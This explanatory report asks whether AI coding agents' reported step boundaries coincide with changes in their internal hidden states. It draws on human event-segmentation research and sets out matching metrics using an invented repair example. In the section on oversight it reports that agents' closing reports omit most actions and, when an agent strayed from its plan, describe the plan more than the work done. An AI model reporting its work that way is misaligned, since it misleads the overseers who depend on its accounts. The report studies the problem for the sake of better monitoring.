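# Do AI agents' reported step boundaries match shifts in their internal processing?

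## What are an agent's steps, and who decides where they begin and end?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by alternating between writing text and calling tools (such as a file reader, a web search or a program that runs tests) whose results it reads. Much of the research on agents concerns coding agents, which write and repair software. A long task can take hundreds of tool calls, but agents usually present their work as a handful of steps, using a checklist of planned work, remarks that one idea has failed and they will try another, and a final summary.

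When an agent writes that it has found the cause of a fault and will now repair it, it reports a boundary between two steps. The model's internal processing may or may not change at that point. Researchers can test this, at least on models whose internals they can access, by recording the numbers the model computes while it runs. A full test needs the agent's reported steps, uncertainty, internal states and tool calls from the same runs. No study appears to have recorded all four together, so the evidence comes from partial tests.

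### Why the edges matter to supervisors

People who supervise agents rely largely on the agents' own accounts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and checked the plan instead of much of the code. Others skimmed the agent's stated reasons and its summaries of changes. One developer described the agent alternating between reasoning and work, and said they glanced at each piece of work to see that it fitted the reasoning before it. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and they mostly handed over small tasks, which need less live watching than a job lasting hours.

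*Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting how freely a coding agent may act, includes a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. Often the agent itself decides where those milestones are. Developers also have other agents do some of the reading, especially for review, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). A reviewing agent can read far more of the record than a person will, but it still has to work out which actions belong together.

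Agents' accounts of their own work may be unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing reports with the logged actions in more than 5,000 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims. The bigger problem for a supervisor is that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work.

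If reported step boundaries line up with shifts inside the model, they are sensible places to stop an agent and check it. If the shift tends to come a few actions earlier, a supervisor who waits for the agent to report a new step will check it after it has already changed course. If the two are unrelated, the list of steps may still be a decent outline of the agent's work, but it doesn't show when the model's processing changed.

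### How an agent runs

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this in layers, often several dozen. Each token enters as a vector (a long list of numbers), and each layer revises that vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) arranges hidden states in a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other, and measures change in both directions. For step boundaries, the relevant change is along the tokens, from earlier text to later.

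The last layer's hidden state yields the probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Two quantities describe how well the prediction is going. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next: with logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. Entropy, which *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) uses to track agents' uncertainty, looks at the whole prediction before the next token is known:

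H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and 3 bits when it spreads it evenly over eight. When an agent's model samples words from its own probabilities, their surprisal equals the entropy on average. A tool result comes from outside the model, so its surprisal can be far higher than the entropy.

Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in software called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to everything that came before, and queries the model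 again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. The model typically writes some reasoning before a call, but outsiders may not be able to read it because Codex receives only a summary and an encrypted block.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trajectory" for the complete record of a run, including its reasoning, messages, tool calls and results. The meaning of "turn" is less settled. Bolin applies it to everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply. From here on, this report uses "turn" more narrowly to mean one model output and the tool result that follows it, if there is one. This sense is more useful for locating boundaries.

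### Four sets of boundaries

A trajectory can have at least four sets of boundaries, and each depends on choices that somebody made.

The first set consists of reported boundaries, where the agent itself marks the end of one step and the start of another. Agents declare some of these as they work. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) instructed coding agents to state each new falsifiable hypothesis about the cause of a problem, and treated each statement as the start of a phase. Half the phases lasted 16 messages or fewer, while one in ten lasted 61 or more. Wei states that a different instruction would have produced a different unit.

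Commercial agents work under such instructions too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to an older coding model, recommends a prompt with instructions to skip the planning tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks, never make a single-step plan, and update the plan after finishing a sub-task. An agent may also keep two sets of steps within one session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 535 sessions with both a structured task list and prose plans, and the two agreed poorly (0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The task lists tended to come early and follow the user's request, while the prose plans tended to come later and cover the next few actions in the code.

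Other reported boundaries appear only in a retrospective report, which the agent writes after the work is done. These are harder to use because, unlike declared boundaries, they have no position in the trajectory. Somebody else has to match a sentence such as "I fixed the date handling and then ran the tests" to particular turns. The agent can also see the whole transcript, including the outcome, when it writes the report, so it could produce a perfectly accurate one by rereading the text, without any access to past hidden states.

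Log boundaries come from the harness's record of tool calls. An analyst might cut the log at every call, at every change of tool, or after every test run. These rules are easy to apply consistently, but they don't account for why the agent made a call. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for grading coding agents' trajectories, treats the same file-reading call as exploration if it comes before any repair and as verification if it comes after one. How the raw log records steps also depends on the harness, so *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) converts logs from different harnesses into a shared format before comparing them.

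A third set of boundaries can be placed where the model's uncertainty, measured as surprisal or entropy, jumps. In a pilot experiment, *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and more after a web search than after running Python code. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) traced entropy through 500 coding trajectories and found that it was high during written reasoning and dropped steeply when the model switched to writing the tool call. A detector that looks for any abrupt change in entropy could therefore fire in every turn because of the format alone. Entropy patterns also varied with the harness when *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested one model. Under one harness, average entropy was lower in runs with more tool calls, while under another, the failed runs had their highest entropy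 at around four calls.

The last set of boundaries comes from change points in the hidden states, where the series of vectors shifts abruptly. To find one, a researcher must choose a layer, a unit of text and a way to summarise thousands of numbers. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) splits written reasoning into sentences and takes one hidden state from the end of each, so its analysis cannot find a boundary within a sentence.

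The way hidden states are summarized can matter even more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, trained a small network to compress a model's hidden states into a form that predicts its own next value, then sorted the results into 12 groups. On mathematics problems, the group stayed the same over stretches of text and changed at points that made sense to a reader, such as the move from manipulating symbols to checking candidate answers. Sorting the raw hidden states of the same layer in the same way produced changes at seemingly arbitrary tokens. Part of the argument for the compressed version is that its divisions are easier to interpret. That is a reasonable goal for interpretability research, but it weakens the method as evidence that internal shifts fall where a reader would put them.

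When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and a jump in hidden states at that point may reflect only the new input.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a booking program fails a test because a booking for 31 March comes back as 30 March. A coding agent fixes the program in 12 turns, with 11 gaps between them. Gap 3, for instance, lies between turns 3 and 4.

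The agent reads the failing test in turn 1 and the code that displays dates in turn 2. In turn 3 it searches for every place where the program converts between time zones, which is the first sign that it suspects the conversion. It reports a new step at gap 3 by opening turn 4 with an announcement that the conversion is pushing the booking back past midnight and that it will correct this. It then reads the conversion code, edits it in turn 5 and runs the test in turn 6. The test fails with the same wrong date.

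That explanation has failed, so the agent undoes its edit in turn 7. In turn 8 it opens the code that saves bookings and finds that it counts the days of the month from zero. At gap 8 it reports another new step, with the new explanation that the program saves the wrong day. The agent looks for other code that depends on the day count (turn 9), makes the repair (turn 10) and runs the test again (turn 11). This time the test passes, and turn 12 is the closing message.

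Suppose researchers had recorded the model's internals throughout. They average the hidden states within each turn and find that the averages change abruptly at gaps 2 and 7. They also measure entropy in the first tokens after each gap and find peaks at gaps 3, 6 and 8. A script that cuts the log after every test run puts boundaries at gaps 6 and 11.

| Kind of boundary | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Reported by the agent | 3, 8 |
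| End of a test run in the tool log | 6, 11 |
| Peak in uncertainty | 3, 6, 8 |
| Change point in hidden states | 2, 7 |

Both reported steps come one gap after a change in hidden states. The reported boundaries could be slightly misplaced, or the agent could be changing direction before it writes the sentence announcing the change. Wei's real trajectories offer weak evidence of such a delay, but in behaviour rather than hidden states. With the declarations removed, a model tried to match blocks of actions to the conjectures that had governed them. It did best when the blocks were divided two messages before the declarations (27.1% correct, against 21.9% at the declared positions and about 10% by chance). Wei did not test whether the difference between the two positions was more than noise.

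Real repairs can also be messier than the invented one. In one repair that Wei describes in full, the agent went through four conjectures, and the longest phase lasted almost six times as long as the shortest. The agent replaced the second conjecture even though it had passed its test, so changes of explanation don't always match test results.

### Why none of the four is the true set

Some of an agent's statements can be checked against outside facts. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and someone can check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. There is no comparable way to check whether a new step began at gap 3 or gap 2. Neither the agent's report nor its hidden states are authoritative, because the report follows instructions about what to report, and the same layer can show steady phases or constant switching depending on the method.

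Outside observers can also divide the same run into different numbers of steps. *AgentPProf* (2026), a tool for analysing long agent runs, compares how people and a model divided 405 coding trajectories. The people marked 2,948 stages. The model placed 4,496 marks in a nested outline, 2,873 at the second level and 1,588 at the third, so the number of steps depends on how far down the outline one reads. Instructions can also raise the count. The prompt in *HISR* (2026), a method for training agents on household tasks, instructs the segmenting model to prefer more segments with fewer turns in each. People can likewise divide a film of everyday activity into large or small events when psychologists ask them to.

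Two sets of step boundaries can therefore differ without either being wrong. Researchers can test whether the two sets coincide more often than randomly placed boundaries would, as long as each set was found independently and both divide the work into steps of similar size.

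## How do people divide experience into events?

Psychologists have studied how people divide activity into events since at least the 1970s, and their main method resembles asking an agent to declare its steps. They show people a film of an ordinary activity, such as someone washing a car, and ask them to report each boundary by pressing a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. Researchers have also scanned people's brains during films and stories, which provides evidence on whether the boundaries people report match internal changes. People in these experiments follow someone else's activity, while an agent chooses its own next action, and this difference matters throughout the comparison.

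### The button-press task

Researchers control the size of the events through the instructions. They ask viewers to mark either the largest units that seem meaningful to them (coarse grain) or the smallest (fine grain). In a film of someone getting ready in the bathroom, a viewer might mark the change from face-washing to flossing under the coarse instruction, and every reach for the tap or the towel under the fine one.

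Films of this kind come from a large collection that Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues (2024) used in *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale*. In each film, an actor performs six or seven scripted actions, which last 80 seconds on average. In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues, 2026), online viewers marked fine-grained events in four of the films, and these averaged 21 seconds.

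As with an agent's steps, no outside fact settles where an event ends, so researchers measure how much viewers agree. Zacks, Kurby and colleagues (2011), in *Prediction Error Associated with the Perceptual Segmentation of Naturalistic Events*, took coarse-grained button presses for five films and found the four moments in each film where presses were most common and the four where they were rarest. On average, 59% of viewers had pressed within a five-second window around a peak, and 1% around a low point. About two in five viewers therefore did not press near even the most popular boundaries, and agreement on a typical boundary is weaker. Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues put the usual reliability of human boundaries at about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. Squaring that figure means even an excellent theory could explain only about 36% of the variation in where people put boundaries.

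Kurby and Zacks (2008) asked whether people's conscious judgements about event boundaries reveal anything about ongoing perception, since people might divide a film into events only because a psychologist has asked them to. Several findings suggest that the judgements do. According to *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information*, people better remember objects they encountered at event boundaries. They also recall a film as well after seeing only the boundary moments as after seeing all of it, but much worse after seeing only the middles of events.

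### Event segmentation theory

The leading explanation of these boundaries is event segmentation theory, which Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007) set out in *Event Perception*. In this theory, people constantly predict what they will perceive next, guided by an event model, a working representation of what is happening now. The model stays stable while small details change because a gate keeps out most new sensory information. It also draws on event schemata, which are long-term knowledge of how such events usually go.

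The brain compares each prediction with what happens. While an event continues, the event model fits and prediction errors stay small. When the activity changes, the model fits less well and the errors grow. This increase causes the brain to reset the model and let in current sensory information to build a new one. Once predictions improve and the errors shrink, the brain stops letting sensory information into the model. People perceive the long stable periods as events and the short periods of change as boundaries.

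Zacks and colleagues give the example of watching a man scrape plates before washing them. After two plates, a viewer can easily predict a third because the movement is repetitive, people who scrape plates usually scrape more of them, and the man seems to want to finish the pile. After the last plate, none of this helps the viewer predict what comes next, so predictions get worse and the viewer's event model changes.

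The same mechanism is supposed to run at several timescales at once, from a few seconds to tens of minutes. Finishing each plate causes a small, brief error, enough to reset a fine-grained event model. A coarse-grained model adds up error over a longer period, so it resets only after a larger and more lasting rise, such as the one at the end of the washing-up. This would explain how one viewer can give two different sets of boundaries for the same film. Viewers aren't necessarily conscious of their event models, so they may notice that something has changed without being able to describe the model that changed.

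Reynolds, Zacks and Braver (2007), in *A computational model of event segmentation from perceptual prediction*, built part of this mechanism as a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. Its input was the positions of 18 points on the body of an actor performing simple actions, such as jumping jacks or chopping down a tree, with no labels for the actions. At each time step, the network predicted where the points would be next. A separate pool of units served as the event model and took in new information only when prediction error jumped. Errors were larger at transitions between actions than within actions, and using those jumps to update the event model improved later predictions.

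However, the simulation's design made that result likely. Each action ran from start to finish, and the next was drawn at random from the collection, so the network could not predict which action would follow. The simulation shows that prediction error is a usable signal of a boundary when events end unpredictably. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether everyday events end that way.

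### Predicting five seconds ahead

In the 2011 film study, Zacks and colleagues paused each film eight times. At each pause, viewers saw two pictures and had to choose the one that showed the film five seconds later. The wrong picture came from a similar film with the same actor and setting. Half of the pauses came 2.5 seconds before one of the popular boundaries, so viewers had to predict across it. The other half came 2.5 seconds before a moment that almost nobody had marked, so viewers had to predict equally far ahead but within an event.

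The 52 people in the first experiment were slower and less accurate when predicting across a boundary. Three further experiments, with 24 or 25 people each, had consistent results. In one, viewers saw a single picture and judged whether it would appear, and they were worse at telling right pictures from wrong ones across a boundary. In another, before seeing any pictures, viewers rated how well they could predict the next few seconds, and they were less confident when a boundary was coming.

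In the last experiment, the researchers scanned viewers to study the substantia nigra, a small midbrain region whose dopamine cells respond to unexpected events. Its right side was more active when people predicted across a boundary than within an event, but the difference was modest (p = 0.04). Nearby regions also responded more strongly when the film resumed and a new event began, though this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much the image had changed.

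The behavioural results are solid evidence that the future is harder to predict near a boundary, but weaker evidence that prediction errors cause people to perceive one. Viewers in the confidence experiment already felt less sure of their predictions 2.5 seconds before the boundary, when nothing had yet contradicted them. A viewer who presses the button at that boundary might be responding to a failed prediction or to growing uncertainty about what comes next.

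### Error or uncertainty?

Prediction error and prediction uncertainty don't always occur together. If the man at the sink suddenly drops a plate, a viewer who confidently expected more scraping makes a large error without having been uncertain. If he scrapes the last plate and pauses, the viewer becomes uncertain before making any error. Some psychologists have proposed uncertainty as the trigger because it would let people start looking for clues before the new event begins.

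Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues compared the two triggers in a computer model. They described each moment of a film with 30 numbers, which summarised the actor's movements and the objects in the scene, especially those near the actor's right hand. The model kept a library of recurrent networks, one for each type of event it had learned. Only one network was active at a time, and it predicted the description of the scene a third of a second ahead. In one version, a large prediction error triggered a search of the library for a better network:

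error(t) = ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖

Here x(t) is the actual description, x̂(t) is the predicted one, and the bars stand for the distance between them. In the other version, the trigger was disagreement among 32 predictions, each made with a different random part of the active network switched off:

uncertainty(t) = (1/31) Σ ‖x̂ₛ(t) − x̄(t)‖², summed over the 32 predictions,

where x̄(t) is their average. The search could end with the model keeping the active network, restarting it, switching to another or creating a new one. Any result except keeping it counted as an event boundary.

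The researchers trained both versions on a single pass through 18 hours of activity and tested them on another 3 hours and 39 minutes. They didn't train either version on human boundaries, but they tuned both to produce about as many boundaries as people did. They scored agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance (the model's own events in shuffled order) and 1 is the typical agreement of one person with the group. The uncertainty version scored 0.46 and the error version 0.32. The uncertainty version also scored higher when both ran with the same settings.

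Both versions differed greatly from humans, as the researchers acknowledge. The uncertainty version also sometimes switched several times in quick succession before settling, so about 15% of the gaps between its consecutive boundaries were shorter than a second. Nobody knows whether brains do something similar. If they do, a person would probably report one boundary for a burst of internal changes, and anyone counting matches would have to decide how to score it.

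Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues later found that error also helps predict where people mark boundaries. They used boundaries from the error and uncertainty versions to predict those that 30 people had marked in four films, and each version explained some variation that the other did not. Together the two versions explained about 20% of the variation, more than half of the 36% that seems possible to explain. Uncertainty's contribution was clearer. The two sets of boundaries were fairly strongly correlated (about 0.5), which makes them hard to separate using ordinary films.

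These measures differ from a language model's surprisal and entropy. A language model can have high entropy because several words would do equally well, while the uncertainty measured here reflects how little a network has learned about the situation. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* reports that Kumar and colleagues found another measure, Bayesian surprise, to be a more robust guide to human boundaries than surprisal or entropy. Bayesian surprise is the amount by which new information changes a model's predictions.

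### Boundaries that everyone can see coming

Shim, Mugisho and colleagues argue in *Generating event boundaries in memory without prediction error* that event boundaries don't require a failure of prediction. Their example is walking through your own front door, which is hardly surprising, even though going through doorways is one of the classic ways to produce the effects of an event boundary in the laboratory. In their view, a boundary occurs when people stop keeping track of recent information because it no longer matters. A surprise can cause that, but so can a fully expected change of task or place.

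To test this, they showed people sequences of 36 pictures, divided into segments of five to seven. Participants had to say whether each picture had already appeared in the current segment, so they could forget the earlier pictures whenever a new segment began. In one condition a clock hand counted down to the next segment. In the other, the hand appeared only once the new segment had started. Afterwards, participants saw two pictures that had been three places apart and said which had come first.

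People usually do worse at this when an event boundary separates the two items. The 71 participants in the analysis did worse too, by about the same amount whether or not they expected the boundary. The drop was probably between 3 and 12 percentage points with the countdown and between 1 and 11 without it (95% confidence intervals).

Even with the countdown, participants could still be slightly surprised, because they couldn't know how long the next segment would be. In a follow-up, every segment therefore had six pictures, and a coloured border marked its start. Some participants again looked for repeats within the segment. Others saw the same sequences but compared each picture with the one two places earlier, a task for which segments didn't matter. In this experiment and a repeat of it, only the participants who had to keep track of segments showed the boundary effect.

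These experiments show that predictable changes can divide people's memories, which is a serious problem for the idea that prediction error is necessary. But participants didn't report boundaries, so the results don't show that people would have pressed a button at the same places. The results do suggest caution with agents, because an agent that finishes one checklist item and starts the next is much like someone watching the countdown. Its prediction error may stay flat even if the information it is using changes completely.

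### Do people's reports match changes in their brains?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small volumes of the brain. At any moment, the readings from one brain region form a pattern that can be written as a list of numbers, much like a language model's hidden state. Researchers can look for moments when this pattern changes abruptly.

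*Discovering Event Structure in Continuous Narrative Perception and Memory* (Baldassano and colleagues, 2017) used a hidden Markov model to divide brain activity into events. This is a statistical method whose "hidden states" are unrelated to those of a language model. It treats a brain region as passing through a series of states, each with its own typical pattern of activity. At each scan, the region either stays in its current state or moves to the next. The method looks for the patterns and switching times that make the recorded data most probable, without using any information about the plot. But for a given number of states, it will find that many whether or not the data contain clear breaks, so its boundaries mean little until someone compares them with other evidence.

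Sensory brain regions changed state often. Regions that combine information over longer periods, such as the angular gyrus and the posterior medial cortex, changed state less often, and their changes matched the boundaries that people reported. Activity in the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, increased at the boundaries, and these increases predicted how strongly the original brain patterns returned when people later recalled the story.

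Geerligs and colleagues (2022), in *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation*, extended the search to the whole cortex and used a different method to find state changes. They found that these changes overlapped particularly strongly with reported boundaries in parts of the frontal lobes and in the anterior insula. How well reports match brain changes therefore depends on the region. Recordings from the visual cortex alone would show many changes that viewers never report.

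### When the brain changes

The hidden Markov model produces a list of switching times, but it doesn't give a continuous measure of change. Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues calculated one for 45 people who watched four silent films of about ten minutes each:

change(t) = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between a region's average pattern over the three scans before time t and its average over the three scans after it. Each scan took about 1.5 seconds. The researchers compared this measure with boundaries from a separate group of viewers.

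Activity patterns at the front of the temporal lobes changed more than usual 11.9 seconds before a reported boundary. A larger change followed in parietal regions, towards the top and back of the brain, 4.5 seconds before the boundary. Patterns across the brain were most stable 11.8 seconds after it. The researchers had already shifted the scans by about six seconds to allow for the slow response of blood flow.

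Reviewers doubted the earliest change. The events averaged 21 seconds, so 11.9 seconds before a boundary is roughly the middle of an event, and the 20-second window on each side of a boundary often includes neighbouring boundaries. What looks like an early response to one boundary might therefore be partly a late response to the previous one. One reviewer suggested rerunning the analysis with boundaries in random places but the same distances apart, to see how much of the pattern the spacing alone could produce. The reviews published with the final version still include this request.

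Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues suggested that brain regions that represent the overall situation update first, and that the change then spreads to regions that process details. They gave the example of a detective story in which the mystery is solved before the story ends. Another reviewer found this unconvincing for simple activities, asking why the brain's picture of the situation would change halfway through a set of jumping jacks. That reviewer thought people's minds might have wandered. *Temporal propagation of neural state boundaries in naturalistic context* also leaves the order in which regions change unsettled.

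The change 4.5 seconds before the boundary is easier to believe, since it was larger and came near the end of a typical event. But the measure averages more than four seconds of scans on each side, and the researchers smoothed the button presses by a similar amount, so the timing of the change is uncertain by more than a second or two. The data are still consistent with brains changing somewhat before people report a boundary, like the agent in the invented repair whose hidden states shifted one gap early.

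### Moving the boundaries with instructions

*Top-down attention shifts behavioral and neural event boundaries in narratives* (De Soares, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether telling people what to pay attention to changes where they divide a story into events. It used 16 stories that each followed two familiar sequences of events at once. One sequence depended on the location, such as a restaurant or an airport, and the other on a social situation, such as a marriage proposal or a business deal. Each sequence had four stages, and the two sequences moved to a new stage at different sentences.

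The researchers recruited 308 people online and gave each person one story. Before the story began, some participants took on a role that fitted the location, such as a restaurant critic, and received four questions, one for each stage. Others got a role and questions that fitted the social situation, and a third group got neither. All participants then marked, sentence by sentence, where a new part of the story began.

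The three groups marked similar numbers of boundaries, about seven per story, but at different points. People who had prepared for the location placed their boundaries closer to the changes in location stage than did people who had prepared for the social situation (p = 0.023). Preparing for the social situation had no detectable effect on how well boundaries matched the social stages, though it did improve memory for social details, so it had changed what people attended to. De Soares and colleagues suggest that social changes may be more gradual, or that people follow the social side of a story anyway. An earlier experiment, *Attentional focus affects how events are segmented and updated in narrative reading*, found an effect for people as well as places. Readers told to focus on characters were more likely to treat a change of character as a boundary.

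A separate group listened to the stories in a scanner after similar preparation. De Soares and colleagues fitted a four-state hidden Markov model to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that earlier work had linked to knowledge of how events unfold. When listeners had prepared for the location, changes in this region moved away from the social boundaries and towards the location boundaries (p = 0.007), as the reported boundaries had. Without that preparation, the changes matched the location boundaries no better than chance.

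However, one group listened in the scanner and a different group marked the boundaries. The story and the instruction were enough to produce similar changes in both groups, so a person's report didn't have to depend on a change in their own brain. Similarly, an agent's reported steps could match changes in its hidden states because both follow something visible in the transcript, such as a failed test or an instruction to declare each new hypothesis.

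## How can reported boundaries be compared with internal ones?

An agent's reported steps could match the changes in its hidden states by chance, especially in a short run. Researchers need to measure how close the match is, and how close a match would be expected by chance, before asking what causes it. Psychologists, and linguists who divide texts into topics, have long worked on both problems, and most of their measures can also be used for agents.

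### Measuring the match

The simplest approach is to write each set of boundaries as a row of zeros and ones, with one digit per gap. In the invented repair, the agent reported boundaries at gaps 3 and 8, so its row is 00100001000. The hidden states changed at gaps 2 and 7, which gives 01000010000. The Hamming distance is the share of positions where the two rows differ, here 4 out of 11, or 0.36. *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance to compare how people and the language model GPT-3 divided stories, with one digit for each break between sentences.

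Hamming distance penalizes a boundary that is off by one gap as much as one that is far away. The test-run script, which marks gaps 6 and 11, also scores 0.36, though neither mark is next to a reported boundary. A list with no boundaries scores better, at 0.18, because most gaps have no reported boundary and an empty list matches the report at all of those gaps.

Precision and recall ignore the gaps that both sets leave empty:

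precision = matched boundaries / internal boundaries

recall = matched boundaries / reported boundaries

These formulas treat the report as the standard by convention, and swapping the two sets swaps the two scores. If only exact matches count, the hidden-state changes score zero on both. Fournier and Inkpen (2012) argue in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* that exact scoring drastically overestimates error, because people who divide up a text often agree that there is a boundary but disagree about where it falls.

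The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance, such as one gap either way. Both hidden-state changes then match, and precision and recall rise to 1. Each reported boundary may count only once, a rule that *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) recommends to avoid double counting. Otherwise, several internal changes near one report would each count as a success. The tolerance must also be small compared with the length of the steps. The two reports cover 6 of the 11 gaps with a tolerance of one gap, but 10 with a tolerance of two, and then even the test-run script scores a match.

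Researchers who divide texts into topics mostly compare boundaries using F1 (a combined score for precision and recall), Pₖ and WindowDiff, according to *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024). Pₖ is calculated from every pair of turns that are k turns apart, where k is half the average step length. It is the share of these pairs that one set of boundaries places in the same step and the other places in different steps. The reported steps in the example last 3, 5 and 4 turns, so k is 2 and there are ten pairs. Turns 1 and 3 belong to the same step according to the report but to different steps according to the hidden states. The two sets disagree on three other pairs, so Pₖ is 0.4.

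WindowDiff uses the same pairs but counts the boundaries between the two turns:

WindowDiff = (1/(N − k)) Σ [b₁(i, i+k) ≠ b₂(i, i+k)], summed over i = 1 to N − k

Here N is the number of turns, b₁ and b₂ are the numbers of boundaries that the two sets place between turns i and i+k, and the bracket equals 1 when b₁ and b₂ differ and 0 when they are equal. The two measures give different results when boundaries are close together, because Pₖ treats two boundaries between a pair of turns the same as one.

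The table scores five sets of marks against the agent's reports. For Hamming distance, Pₖ and WindowDiff, lower is better.

| Marks | Hamming distance | Precision, within one gap | Recall, within one gap | Pₖ | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state changes (2, 7) | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uncertainty peaks (3, 6, 8) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ends of test runs (6, 11) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
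| No marks | 0.18 | undefined | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A mark at every gap | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The last row is an extreme case of over-segmentation, placing far more marks than the standard has. It gives perfect recall, so high recall alone is not evidence of a match. Milder cases are common. GPT-3 divided one of the stories that Michelmann and colleagues used into 139 events, while human listeners' combined judgements gave 30. WindowDiff detects the extra marks better than Pₖ, but it can also hide a real match among them. An observer in Wei's study who placed too many marks found far more declared boundaries than expected by chance, yet scored barely better than random on Pₖ.

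Pₖ and WindowDiff also score the hidden-state changes no better than a blank list. Fournier and Inkpen propose counting edits instead, where adding a boundary, deleting one, or moving one to the next gap is one edit. Their score is the number of gaps minus the number of edits, divided by the number of gaps. It is 9/11 for both the hidden-state changes and a blank list. Precision and recall within a stated tolerance are easier to interpret for sparse boundaries like an agent's steps, provided researchers also report the number of marks and compare the result with chance.

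### What chance would produce

The perfect precision and recall in the table are weak evidence that the reports match the hidden-state changes, because two random marks would also match both reports within one gap about 16% of the time. Two marks can fall in 11 gaps in 55 ways, and 9 of those match both reports, with one mark at gap 2, 3 or 4 and the other at gap 7, 8 or 9. Two random marks would match at least one report 82% of the time.

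The three uncertainty peaks include both reported boundaries exactly. That is less likely to happen by chance, since 9 of the 165 ways to place three marks (about 5%) include both. But a researcher who had decided in advance to accept matches within one gap would have to use 38% instead, so researchers should fix the tolerance before they see the results.

Adding runs quickly makes chance a less likely explanation for the matches. With three runs like this one, both change points would match both reports in every run by chance only about four times in a thousand. Real runs differ in length and rarely match perfectly, so researchers use a permutation test. They place the marks at random within each run thousands of times, add up the matches across runs each time, and count how often the random total is at least as high as the real one. Michelmann and colleagues used 100,000 random orderings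 of the sentences in a story.

The test depends on how the random boundaries are placed. Real boundaries tend to be spread out, while random ones often fall side by side, where they can't match two distant reports. In *The neural basis of event segmentation*, Oetringer, Gözükara and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the length of every stable period in their brain recordings and shuffled only the order. In the invented repair, the hidden states are stable for 2, 5 and 5 turns. Those lengths can be arranged in three orders, one of which matches both reports, so the chance of a full match rises from 16% to 33%.

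Boundaries may also be more common in some parts of a run than in others. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for position in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a study of how an agent settles on its next move. They grouped sentences of the agent's reasoning by their hidden states. One group contained 14.0% of the sentences where the agent settled on a move, but only 5.9% of comparison sentences from similar positions in the same pieces of reasoning. Without matched positions, such a difference might have reflected only how far the reasoning had progressed.

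A permutation test shows whether a match beats chance but doesn't give a score that is comparable between layers. In *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation*, Geerligs and colleagues faced the same problem with brain regions, where the typical stable period ranged from 4.5 to 27.2 seconds. They rescaled the number of matches:

overlap = (observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

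The maximum has two versions. In the absolute version, a brain region scores 1 only if all its changes fall on reported boundaries. In the relative version, it scores 1 if it has as many matches as the number of changes and the number of reported boundaries allow, so a region that changes constantly can still score 1 if it changes at every reported boundary. Some visual regions with many brief states did well on the relative version. A layer whose hidden states change every few words might also do well, but a supervisor could not use it to find an agent's steps.

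Chance agreement can score above zero on such scales. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* rescales the correlation between one person's button presses and everyone else's, using the lowest and highest values possible for that number of presses, so a person who pressed at random would usually score above zero.

### Before, with or after

If hidden states changed shortly before the reports across many runs, as they do in the example, that would suggest that the agent changes direction and then reports it. If the changes and reports happened at the same time, both might be responses to something in the transcript. If the changes came only after the reports, the reports might be causing them, because the model processes its own words.

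Researchers estimate the lag by shifting one set of marks relative to the other and finding the offset that gives the most matches. *Coarser event segmentation and impaired temporal order memory in subclinical ADHD* uses a version of this method to compare the timing of individual people's button presses with typical boundaries. Trying several offsets also makes chance matches more likely. Two random marks match both reports exactly about 2% of the time, but about 5% of the time if the analyst may also shift them one gap either way. Oetringer and colleagues avoided this problem by using one section of their film to choose the delay and leaving that section out of the main analysis.

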